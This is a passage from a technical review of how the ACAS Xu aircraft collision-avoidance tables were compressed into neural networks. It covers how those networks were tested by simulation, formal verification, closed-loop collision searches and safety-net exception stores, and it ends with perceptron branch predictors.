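The networks that Julian and colleagues described differ slightly from the public ones that other researchers test. Boniol and colleagues report that the public networks have 50 units per layer. That gives each network 13,305 weights and constants, for a total of about 599,000. A proof about the public networks doesn't automatically apply to a version with 45 units.

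Dividing the table prevents each network from using patterns that its part shares with the others. Boniol and colleagues suggest that another division might suit the networks better, since time mattered least in their decision diagrams. Nobody has compared the alternatives on ACAS Xu.

Julian and Kochenderfer later used still smaller networks for two simplified systems. For horizontal turns, an array of 40 networks took up 442 KB instead of the table's 40.6 MB and gave the table's advisory 97.9% of the time. For climbs and descents, an array of nine took up 103 KB instead of 1.22 GB and matched the table 94.9% of the time. The second saving is overstated because the nine networks handle only intruders in level flight, while the table also covers climbing and descending ones.

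### Two repairs to the training data

By then the designers had updated the score table because the old one too often gave split advisories, where the system announces "clear of conflict" between two turns. Julian and colleagues simulated 45 networks trained on the new table and found that near mid-air collisions were about 25% more frequent than with the table itself. They traced the increase to two features of the training data.

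To keep the system from ending an alert too early, the table lowers the score for "clear of conflict" when the previous advisory was a turn and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they flew straight on. Other penalties in the table fade out gradually across neighbouring states, but this one stops abruptly. Far from the intruder, the score is about zero just outside the affected region and −15 or lower just inside it.

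A ReLU network's output is continuous, so where the table's scores jump, the network can only approximate the jump with a steep slope. Fitting that slope uses weights that are also needed to fit other parts of the table, and the scores became less accurate there too.

Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had ordinary code add it to the network's output. The code needs only geometry. Let $(x,y)$ be the intruder's position relative to the drone, and let $(u,w)$ be its relative velocity. The time to the closest approach, and the distance at that time, are

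$$t=-\frac{xu+yw}{u^2+w^2},\qquad d=\sqrt{(x+tu)^2+(y+tw)^2}$$

Suppose both aircraft fly at 500 feet per second and the intruder is 10,000 feet straight ahead. If it is coming head-on, the relative velocity is $(-1000,0)$, so $t$ is 10 seconds and $d$ is zero, and the penalty applies. If it is crossing at a right angle, the relative velocity is $(-500,500)$, so $t$ is again 10 seconds, but $d$ is about 7,070 feet and there is no penalty.

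This repair also helps the assessor, because it moves one rule from the network back into code that someone can read and trace to a requirement.

ACAS Xu adjusts its scores in flight using terms called online costs. These adjustments had less effect on the network than on the table because the asymmetric loss used in training pushes the best score up and the others down, which widens the gap between them.

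For example, suppose the table scores "clear of conflict" at −1 and a strong right turn at −1.5. An online cost of 1 lowers "clear of conflict" to −2, so the strong turn continues. A network with a wider gap between the two scores might give −0.6 and −1.9 instead. The same cost then lowers "clear of conflict" to −1.6, which is still higher than the turn's score, so the turn ends early.

Julian and colleagues kept the same target scores but changed which advisory counted as best in the loss. They first applied the online costs to the table, then used the advisory with the best resulting score. In the example, training would now raise the strong turn's score instead of lowering it.

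This ties the networks to one set of online costs, so retuning the system may require retraining them. Some costs should be safe to change. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that ACAS X also uses online costs to obey messages from another aircraft, such as "do not turn left". Those costs are large, so they would probably outweigh the wider gap.

An assessor has to add the penalty and the online costs to both the repaired networks and the table before comparing them. Otherwise the assessor will count some intended differences as errors.

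### What the simulations showed

Julian and colleagues ran the updated table and three versions of the array through 10 million simulated encounters. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
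| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% | 1 |
| First array | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% | 0.97 |
| Penalty removed | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% | 0.97 |
| Online costs included as well | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% | 0.97 |

Removing the penalty reduced collisions more than including the online costs did, but it reduced reversals less. Each change also increased the number of alerts, so part of the safety gain probably came from alerting more often. Julian and colleagues give no results for a single large network trained on the updated table, so it is unclear how much of the first array's poor result came from dividing the table.

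The paper describes the final array as better than the table on everything except reversals, which it says rose slightly. Reversals rose by 16% in relative terms. Collisions fell by only 1.4%, which may be due to chance.

We can estimate the noise by assuming that every encounter counts equally. The table then had 1,472 near mid-air collisions and the final array had 1,451. Counts of rare events typically vary by about their square root, so the difference between two independent counts varies by about the square root of their sum.

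| Compared with the table | Difference in collisions | Typical noise | Difference divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First array | +374 | 58 | 6.5 |
| Penalty removed | +92 | 55 | 1.7 |
| Online costs included as well | −21 | 54 | −0.4 |

The first array was clearly worse than the table. The final array can't be statistically distinguished from the table, because the true difference could be anywhere from about 9% fewer collisions to 6% more. That is still a good result for a replacement about a thousandth of the size, but it doesn't show that the network is safer.

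This estimate treats the two runs as independent, but both used the same encounters, which reduces the noise. A difference of 21 would then stand out from the noise only if fewer than about 110 of the 10 million encounters had ended differently in the two runs. That seems unlikely, since the alert rates show that only one of the two systems issued an alert in at least 190,000 encounters.

The assumption of equal weights may also be wrong. The 2016 simulations weighted each encounter by how likely it was in real airspace, and the larger test may have done the same. Very uneven weights would add noise. Weighting could also reduce noise, because, as Katz and colleagues explain, a simulation can deliberately generate too many dangerous encounters and then give each one less weight. For a 1.4% difference to stand out between independent runs, the simulation using the table would need to produce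 roughly 39,000 near mid-air collisions instead of 1,472.

The same doubt applies to the first large network. If all 1.5 million encounters had equal weight, its better result would mean about 191 collisions against 232, a gap of twice the noise. The test weighted encounters differently, so this figure is only a rough guide. Julian and colleagues also warned that the test concentrated on near misses, so the network might not reduce alerts in ordinary traffic.

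The simulations provided little evidence about encounters with several intruders at once, though handling these was a main reason for keeping the scores. Julian and colleagues show one example, in which ten aircraft all used the networks for 80 seconds and stayed at least 5,564 feet apart. They don't show the same encounter with the aircraft using the table.

Julian and colleagues think any advantage the network has comes from how it handles states between grid points. Their table used the nearest stored state, while the network's output changes smoothly between those points. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near mid-air collision.

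However, a table can also give smooth scores. According to Katz and colleagues, ACAS X blends the scores of the surrounding grid points, a method called multilinear interpolation. For the drone's intruder on the left at 2.5 km, this means adding a quarter of each score at 1 km to three quarters of the matching score at 3 km. The result is −1.5 for "clear of conflict", −3.5 for a left turn and −1 for a right turn, the same scores the drone's network gives.

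For ACAS Xu, blending across six inputs would mean reading up to 64 grid points for each state, which would be slower than a single lookup. Julian and colleagues didn't compare the network with a blended table, so some or all of the network's apparent advantage may come from the rounding in the table they used.

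## Checking the network against the table and in simulated flight

The simulations showed no clear difference between the final networks and the table. Simulations also cover only a sample of encounters, so they can miss a rare one that ends in a collision. An assessor can ask for four other checks, each more demanding than the last: how often the network agrees with the table overall, how often it agrees where the table calls for a turn, whether a stated property holds for every input in some range, and whether an aircraft that follows the network's advice ever collides.

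### Agreement overall and agreement on turns

Policy error counts every state equally. The best advisory in most states of an ACAS Xu table is "clear of conflict", so a network can have a low policy error and still get many turn advisories wrong.

Boniol and colleagues measured the two kinds of state separately. They took five of the 45 public networks, one for each previous advisory, and compared each with its table state by state:

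| Network | Agreement where the table gives clear of conflict | Agreement where the table gives a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

They don't give the share of states in each column. Suppose that 95% of the states are clear of conflict. Over a million states, network 1 would then do as follows:

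| | States | Wrong advisories | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 950,000 | 21,280 | 2.2% |
| Turn | 50,000 | 21,280 | 42.6% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 42,560 | 4.3% |

This network gets more than two turns in five wrong, even though its policy error is only 4.3%. A program that always answered "clear of conflict" would have a policy error of 5% on the same states and would never prevent a collision. If 98% of the states were clear of conflict, that program would have a lower policy error than the network, 2% against 3%.

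The figure for turns still counts a weak right turn in place of a strong one the same as a left turn towards the intruder. An assessor should ask for the full breakdown, with a row for each advisory in the table and a column for each advisory from the network. Julian and colleagues published one for their single large network, which reproduced 90–94% of the turning advisories.

Bad copying probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 90–94% to 57–70%, because the public networks may have been trained on a different table. The 2018 table has 120 million states in all, while each of the five 2026 tables has about 90 million. Boniol and colleagues cite a December 2020 standard for their grids, which is at least three years newer than the public networks.

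The comparison has a second problem. Each public network handles one value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, while each table covers ten. Boniol and colleagues picked the first network for each previous advisory, presumably the one for a time of zero. They don't say whether they left out the table's other nine values. If they kept them, they tested each network partly on encounters meant for other networks.

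Training new networks on the 2026 tables and repeating the count could settle both doubts. For now, although the 57 to 70% range is a good reason to distrust an average, it is a poor estimate of how well a network copies its own training table.

Even if the network matched the table at every grid point, the states between those points would remain unchecked. To cover them, an engineer has to specify how the network should behave there and prove that it does.

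### How a program proves a property

*Reluplex* explains its method on a network with one input $x$, two ReLU units and one output $y$:

$$y=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

Suppose we want to know whether any input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The program splits each unit into two variables, its sum before the ReLU ($p$) and its value after ($q$). That gives three ordinary equations, $p_1=x$, $p_2=-x$ and $y=q_1+q_2$, and two ReLU conditions, $q_1=\max(0,p_1)$ and $q_2=\max(0,p_2)$. The program starts with every variable at zero and repairs one fault at a time:

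| Repair | $x$ | $p_1$ | $q_1$ | $p_2$ | $q_2$ | $y$ | Fault that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $y$ is below 0.5 |
| raise $y$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $q_1+q_2$ is not $y$ |
| raise $q_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $q_1$ is not $\max(0,p_1)$ |
| raise $p_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $p_1$ is not $x$ |
| raise $x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $p_2$ is not $-x$ |
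| lower $p_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

The answer is yes, for example at $x=0.5$. The method extends simplex, the standard procedure for linear equations and bounds, by letting the ReLU conditions fail temporarily.

Proving a property means showing that no input violates it. Suppose the property is that inputs between −1 and 1 never give an output of 1.5 or more. Both $q_1$ and $q_2$ can be as high as 1, so the program's first upper bound on $y$ is 2, which is too high to rule out 1.5. The program then splits the problem into two cases. If $p_1$ is zero or more, so is $x$, which makes $q_2$ zero and $y$ at most 1. If $p_1$ is zero or less, $q_1$ is zero and $y$ is again at most 1. Neither case allows 1.5, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

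Splitting also makes proofs slow. A public ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and splitting on all of them would produce $2^{300}$ cases. *Reluplex* proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, the program often had to split on only about 10% of the units before the limits on the other variables settled the rest.

### The ten properties

The public networks store costs, so the lowest score is the best. This table lists the ten properties, what happened when the program checked them in 2017, and which of the 2026 tables break them:

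| Property | Networks checked | Result in *Reluplex* | Tables that break it, by previous advisory, in Boniol and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 hold, 4 ran out of time | clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 2. Same encounter: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 holds, 35 fail | clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
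| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | all hold | none |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: not clear of conflict | 42 | all hold | none |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | holds | weak right, strong right |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | holds | none |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | ran out of time | weak left, weak right |
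| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | fails | none (applies to one table) |
| 9. Intruder near after a weak right: strong left | 1 | holds | none |
| 10. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | holds | none |

The recorded times add up to about ten days of computing. Property 6 alone took 50 hours on one network.

The short descriptions make the properties sound broader than they are. Property 3 covers only distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, out of a range of over 60,000 feet, and applies only when the intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead and both aircraft are fast. Property 5 covers distances from 250 to 400 feet when the aircraft have already lost vertical separation. Two aircraft that close are already in a near mid-air collision, so the proof does not show that the network helps avoid one. Property 7 covers the full range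 of all five inputs, but the program could not finish checking it on the one network it was tried on.

A network can fail a property and still be acceptable. The engineers accepted the 35 failures of property 2 because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. For property 8, however, the program found an input where the network disagreed with the table. This confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

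*Reluplex* also tested whether small changes to the inputs could change the advisory. For one of five arbitrary states, the program found a change of advisory when each input could move by up to 0.05, and proved that none occurred within 0.025. This test suits image recognition better than collision avoidance. A slightly altered picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, but ACAS Xu has to switch from "clear of conflict" to a turn somewhere, so a state next to that boundary will always fail the test, even if the network is correct.

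### Faster tools and wrong answers

The original checks took from seconds to days, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), and some never finished. The contest's two-minute limit comes from a six-hour cap on the whole set, so it doesn't measure how long a proof takes. The contest has 15 more checks than the 2017 work because it runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks.

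The best tools in the 2026 contest first use a graphics processor to compute limits on the network's outputs over whole ranges of inputs. They still split problems into cases, but only where those limits are too loose, as in the two-unit example.

An assessor also has to ask whether the tool itself is correct. The 2017 program used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations when the error passed a threshold, but *Reluplex* acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

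Verification tools sometimes give wrong answers or report a violation without a valid example. Ladner and colleagues count both kinds of error across all the networks in the 2026 contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 checks and had one error. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, settled 2,637 and had 94. An early version of a tool called Agate had 955. The organisers would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, running two unrelated tools on the same property is a sensible precaution.

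Rounding causes problems even when the tools work correctly. Most tools assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds, so their results can differ when scores almost tie. Earlier contests accepted examples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both got credit. Since 2026 an example has to satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the example doesn't count against another tool's proof. An engineer can avoid much of this problem by building a margin into the property, for instance by requiring the right turn's score to beat the others by more than the rounding error.

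Some newer work estimates how likely a violation is instead of checking whether one exists. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) puts upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates property 2. These bounds could help an assessor decide whether 35 failures matter. However, the paper describes property 2 as forbidding "clear of conflict" from being the best advisory, while the original property forbids it from being the worst. The paper's wording would count the sensible advisory for a distant, slow intruder as unsafe. The mistake may be only in the description, but it's a reason to check a property's formula and not rely on its number.

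### When the table breaks the property

A proof that a network satisfies a property is less reassuring if the table violates it. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables using their decision diagrams, which reproduce the tables' advisories exactly. For each property, they checked whether the table gives a forbidden advisory in any of the states the property covers. Each failure came with an example state that anyone can look up in the table.

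The failures of properties 1 and 2 are hard to interpret. Both properties are about scores, but the diagrams hold only advisories, so Boniol and colleagues must have restated the properties, and they don't say how. The two properties cover the same encounters and fail on the same three tables, which suggests that they restated both as the same requirement, perhaps that the system issues "clear of conflict".

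That would be a much stricter demand. In the drone's table, an intruder on the left at 1 km gives scores of −6 for clear of conflict, −8 for a left turn and −1 for a right turn. Clear of conflict isn't the worst option, so the original property 2 would hold, but the stricter version would fail because the drone turns right. To find out whether the ACAS Xu tables really break properties 1 and 2, someone would have to check the stored scores. For property 1, they would also have to confirm that a score of 1,500 means the same thing in the tables as in the networks.

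Properties 5 and 7 concern advisories, so they needed no such change. The tables violate both, but neither violation contradicts a 2017 proof. The proof of property 5 covers only the case where the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and the table for that case also satisfies the property. The failures occur when the previous advisory was a right turn, a case nobody had tested on the networks. Property 7 was never proved. Boniol and colleagues write that several properties shown to hold on the networks fail on the tables, but only the results for properties 1 and 2 could directly contradict a proof, and the wording of those two properties probably changed.

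The table can conflict with the properties used to check the network. When an intruder is close on the left and the previous advisory was a weak right turn, Property 5 requires a strong right, but the table sometimes gives a different advisory. In those cases, a network can't satisfy the property without making policy errors. Checking can't settle whether the network should match the table or satisfy the property, so the engineers have to decide.

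There is good reason to treat the table as the reference at its grid points, because its scores, unlike a one-line property, account for many possible futures. But people chose the penalties, the model of aircraft motion and the grid, and a property can expose a mistake in any of these. Between grid points the table gives only a rounded answer, so a written property may be the better reference there.

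It makes sense to test every property on the table before training a network. For each failure, the engineers should record whether they will change the property or the table. If they had tested property 2 this way, they could have learned at the start whether the networks' bias towards the previous advisory came from the table.

Diagrams also allow properties that compare one input with another. Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh property, that the advisory is clear of conflict if the intruder comes from behind and is no faster than the drone. It holds on all five tables. They argue that tools for networks mostly handle separate ranges for each input and can't easily express "no faster than". That was true of the contest's old file format, but the version that Ladner and colleagues describe for 2026 supports such comparisons and properties that involve more than one network.

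### Working backwards from a collision

Each of these properties concerns a single output, but a collision results from a long series of outputs. The aircraft turns, the encounter changes, and a second later the network gives new advice. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) includes this motion in a closed-loop check.

The simulated flights assume that the sensors are perfect, the drone obeys every advisory immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. A real system has to cope with much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe in these.

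Trying every possible start would take too long, and most encounters end harmlessly. Bak and Tran therefore began with the collisions and worked backwards:

1. They divided all the possible near mid-air collisions into small cells, 500 feet wide in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. With five previous advisories and two kinds of vertical motion, this made 1,267,200 cells.
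2. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the turn the drone was making.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid and ran the networks on them. If a network would not have advised that turn, the state could not have led to this collision, and they dropped it.
4. They repeated this from the states that remained. If none remained, the cell was safe. If the trail led back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, they had a complete path from normal flight to a collision.

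The rounding leaves a finite number of inputs to search. The search runs the networks without analyzing their weights, so it works for a network of any size or design.

It usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the paths without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In one case the drone flies at 140 feet per second (about 83 knots) and the intruder at 1,113. The network advises a right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but it mostly advises weak turns, and 56 seconds later the aircraft are 309 feet apart. Under the same assumptions, a strong right turn held from the first alert until the aircraft were flying parallel would have left about 2,600 feet between their paths. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the turn can start sooner, but the range may not be the main problem.

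Another case is worse, because the network's advice causes the collision. A fast intruder approaches a slow drone from behind on the left and is due to cross to its right. If neither aircraft turned, they would pass about 4,260 feet apart, by the closest-approach formula given earlier. The network advises right turns for most of a minute. These turns take the drone into the intruder's path, and the two aircraft end up 254 feet apart.

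A third collision takes 159 seconds to develop and involves an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder's bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees and the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran think this jump in the angle input probably caused the collision. Christensen and colleagues propose removing the jump by using sines and cosines of the angle.

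### What they could prove safe

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the drone's speed restricted to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They used finer cells, checked 3.7 million of them in about 32 minutes, and found no path to a collision. When they lowered the range to 950 to 1,000 feet per second, collisions reappeared, including one at 964 feet per second in the system without rounding. In that collision, the aircraft came within 498.5 feet of each other, just inside the 500-foot threshold.

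The proof covers a narrow case. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, let alone most drones. The proof also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs before running the networks. Engineers could build the system that way, but it would lose the smooth behaviour between grid points that Julian and colleagues saw as the network's advantage.

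Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could enter and leave it between two checks. Bak and Tran say their method could be extended to cover every moment. Clavière and colleagues cover every moment, but for a much smaller problem, with both aircraft at the same altitude, speeds starting at 700 and 600 feet per second, and a sensor range of 8,000 feet.

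Other closed-loop checks make similar trade-offs. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* introduced a set of closed-loop test problems for these networks, but Bak and Tran note that earlier forward-looking methods had worked only for small sets of starting positions. In 2019 Julian and Kochenderfer proved that their simplified horizontal system was safe at one fixed speed for each aircraft, using 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's search handled the same two speeds with the larger public networks in about a minute. However, Julian and Kochenderfer's method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and a pilot's delay, while Bak and Tran's assumes that none of these occur.

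Simulation could have found some of the collisions but not the full range. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same easy conditions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions. The fastest drone in these collisions flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, all 150 million encounters produced only about seven collisions. At that rate, roughly 93% of batches would contain none, and an engineer who ran just one batch would probably conclude that the system was safe.

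### Whether the network is to blame

The title of Bak and Tran's paper calls the compression unsafe. Their results show that the networks are unsafe, but they report no search on the original table, so their work doesn't show whether the compression caused the collisions. Some may come from the table, which also has a limited range and also let some aircraft collide in simulations with noisy sensors. The sudden reversal at 180 degrees looks more like a fault of the networks, because a table can store matching scores on both sides of that line.

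Bak and Tran also ran the public networks without the full system's online costs. Including those costs might have prevented some of the collisions or caused others.

*Reluplex* mentions an earlier study that looked for collision-free regions in an ACAS X table, but that study used a different search on a different version of the system. Repeating Bak and Tran's search on the ACAS Xu table should be fairly easy for anyone who has the table, because the method only needs the controller's advisory in each state. If the table avoided the collisions that the networks caused, engineers would need to repair the networks. If the table also led to collisions, they would need to fix it first, because even a perfect copy of it would be unsafe.

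## Containing the errors that remain

Every ACAS Xu network gives some advisories that differ from those in the table it replaces, and checking can find these errors but not remove them. Engineers can accept the remaining errors and design the rest of the system to limit the harm they do. In collision avoidance, the main method is a safety net, a small table listing the inputs the network gets wrong, which the software consults before running the network. Processors and databases can limit the harm from errors with less overhead, and a phone's speech recogniser can do without such safeguards.

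### How a safety net works

Engineers build and use a safety net in four steps:

1. They train the network as usual.
2. They run it on every state in the table and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Wherever the two differ, they store the state and the table's advisory.
4. In flight, the software rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and looks for it in the store. If the state is there, the software issues the stored advisory. If not, it runs the network.

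The drone network from earlier matches its four-row table everywhere, so its store would be empty. Suppose the engineers add a distance of 2.5 km to the grid, and the new rows of the table give "clear of conflict". For an intruder on the left, the comparison looks like this:

| Grid distance | Table | Network | Stored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | turn right | turn right | no |
| 2.5 km | clear of conflict | turn right | yes |
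| 3 km | clear of conflict | clear of conflict | no |

The right side mirrors the left, so the store holds two of the six states. If the sensors measure 2.6 km, the software rounds to 2.5 km, finds the state in the store and issues "clear of conflict". If they measure 2.9 km, it rounds to 3 km, finds no match in the store and runs the network, which gives the right answer for that state.

The combined system matches the table at every grid point, no matter how badly the network was trained. As Christensen and colleagues point out, a poor network only makes the store larger. An assessor therefore needs to trust only the comparison, the store and the code that searches it, not the training data or the loss function.

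The comparison has to use the same code and arithmetic as the aircraft, or differences in rounding could make a state that passed on a workstation fail in flight. Repeating the comparison is practical for the simplified systems. Christensen and colleagues' vertical system takes about 46 microseconds per answer on a desktop processor, so checking all 36.5 million states would take about half an hour.

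### Checking boxes instead of points

The first safety net for ACAS Xu, from 2021, also covered the space between grid points. According to Christensen and colleagues, the engineers divided the inputs into boxes whose corners were neighbouring grid points, then used verification tools to find every advisory the network could give anywhere inside each box. A box passed if the table gave each of those advisories at at least one of the box's corners, and the safety net stored the boxes that failed.

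When the side is fixed and only the distance varies, each box is an interval. When the intruder is on the drone's left, the table gives "turn right" at 1 km and "clear of conflict" at 2.5 km. The network gives "turn right" throughout that interval, so the interval passes. Between 2.5 and 3 km, the table gives "clear of conflict" at both ends, but the network still gives "turn right" until about 2.67 km. That interval fails and goes into the store.

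The engineers first ran DeepPoly, a fast tool that calculates limits on a network's outputs, and passed the boxes it couldn't settle to two exact tools, Reluplex and Planet. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each network design, and the exact tools took 48 to 63 hours.

To keep the work manageable, they fixed the time until loss of vertical separation at zero, the drone's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414. That left 304,000 boxes. Covering all speeds would take 121 times as many, about 36.8 million, because a grid with 12 values for each speed has 11 intervals for each. At the same rate, the exact tools would need eight to ten months of computing, although many computers could share the work.

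The box check covers real inputs that fall between grid points, but it is more lenient about which advisory is correct. If the table gives a strong left at one corner of a box and a strong right at another, the network can give either one anywhere in the box. It can even pass the check while giving the wrong turn at a corner, as long as that turn is allowed in every box that meets there. The point-by-point comparison would catch that error.

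### Why the vertical system's store is so large

Christensen and colleagues compared every grid point for two simplified systems, one for horizontal turns and one for climbs and descents. The numbers of exceptions below follow from the shares they report.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get wrong | 0.35% | 2.23% |
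| Exceptions in the store | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The store makes up 99.4% of the vertical system. It has over a hundred times as many exceptions as the horizontal one, and it uses a general-purpose search tree that takes about 280 bytes for each. If each exception took the 17 bytes mentioned earlier, four for each of the four inputs and one for the advisory, the whole system would take up about 15 MiB by Christensen and colleagues' own figures, rather than the 20 MiB they estimate.

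The vertical networks' high error share is harder to explain. In tests of different network designs, the typical vertical network left a share of its states as exceptions that was 10 to 100 times smaller than the typical horizontal network's. In the finished systems, the vertical share is over six times the horizontal one. A few bad networks could raise the average without moving the median. With nine networks, one that got 20% of its states wrong would produce an average of 2.2% even if the others were perfect. Publishing the share for each network would show whether this happened, and if it did, retraining one or two might shrink the store of exceptions considerably.

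An engineer can store the exceptions in even less space by numbering the states. Each vertical network covers about 4 million states, so 22 bits are enough to identify a state, and four more identify one of the nine advisories. At 26 bits each, the 814,000 exceptions take up 2.6 MB, and the whole system takes up about 4 MB, compared with 18 MB for a plain array of advisories. The horizontal system can't be made smaller than its array this way, because its networks alone are four times the array's size.

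The storage format also affects how large the network should be. Removing one exception frees enough space for 70 extra weights if each exception takes 280 bytes, but not even for one if it takes 26 bits. Engineers should therefore settle the format before they choose the network. In Christensen and colleagues' tests, three to five layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Wider layers rarely reduced the exceptions further, and their results varied more from one training run to the next.

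The 2021 design had the opposite balance, with 122 to 218 MB of networks and at most 162 kB of exceptions. Those two figures probably cover different ranges of encounters. The exceptions cover only one pair of speeds, but 122 MB would hold about 2,300 networks at the roughly 53 KB that Boniol and colleagues give for one with 50 units per layer. They also cite a later estimate of at least 65 MB for networks and a safety net that replace one table with one input fixed. Their decision diagrams reproduce a whole table's advisories in 1.8 to 2.8 MB. A system that needs only advisories therefore has little reason to use a network with a safety net, unless the two can be stored much more compactly.

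A safety net of this kind also doesn't correct the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders or an intruder's position is uncertain. Correcting the second-best advisory as well would make the store many times larger, because the 2016 network's best two advisories differed from the table's in nearly a quarter of states.

### Where the guarantee stops

Christensen and colleagues' guarantee covers only the grid points, and real aircraft are almost never exactly on one. The system rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point and always gives the table's advisory for that point, which may not be the best one for the actual encounter. In the horizontal system, the grid's bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, that is a sideways shift of about 1,600 feet, over three times the horizontal distance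 that counts as a near mid-air collision.

Blending the scores of surrounding grid points, as ACAS X does, reduces this problem, but a safety net that stores only advisories has no scores to blend. It can match the table at every grid point and still behave differently between them from a system that blends the same table's scores. Christensen and colleagues leave the extension to continuous inputs for later work.

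A full-scale system would also be much larger. The simplified horizontal system assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second and covers distances only up to 56,000 feet. The real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, and requires detection of head-on traffic at about 85,000 feet. With similar grid spacing, the full-scale system would have 48 billion states across the 40 combinations of time and previous advisory.

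If the networks still got 0.35% of states wrong, the store would hold 168 million exceptions. Even at 34 bits each, they would take up about 700 MB, more than the flight management computer's 512 MB of working memory. To fit the store into the computer's 128 MB of permanent storage, the networks would have to match the table in about 99.94% of states, even with no space set aside for the networks themselves. One pass through all 48 billion states would take 11 days at the horizontal system's desktop speed. These figures are rough, because nobody knows what share of states a full-scale network would get wrong.

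### Branch prediction in processors

The hardware around a network can also catch its errors, without a list of exceptions. A processor starts each instruction before the previous ones have finished, so when it reaches a branch, such as "if the distance is under 2 km, turn", it may not know yet whether the condition holds. A network can predict the outcome, and the processor starts work on the instructions that would follow. The processor still evaluates the condition, and if the prediction was wrong, it discards that work and takes the other path. A wrong prediction loses time but doesn't change the program's result.

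The usual predictor is a table indexed by the outcomes of recent branches. Each entry is a two-bit counter that goes up when the branch is taken and down when it isn't. Each extra branch of history doubles the table's size, so a history of 30 branches requires $2^{30}$ counters, or about 1.07 billion. These would take up 268 MB, far too much for memory that must be read within a cycle or two.

Jiménez and Lin (2001), in *Dynamic Branch Prediction with Perceptrons*, replaced the counters with perceptrons, which are networks with a single unit. Each past branch $x_i$ counts as +1 if the program took it and −1 if not. The perceptron computes

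$$y=w_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i x_i$$

and predicts "taken" if $y$ is zero or more. A history of 30 branches needs 31 weights, one for each branch and one for the branch's general tendency. At up to nine bits per weight, that comes to 35 bytes at most. Ideally each branch in the program has its own perceptron, but a thousand of them would still take only 35 KB.

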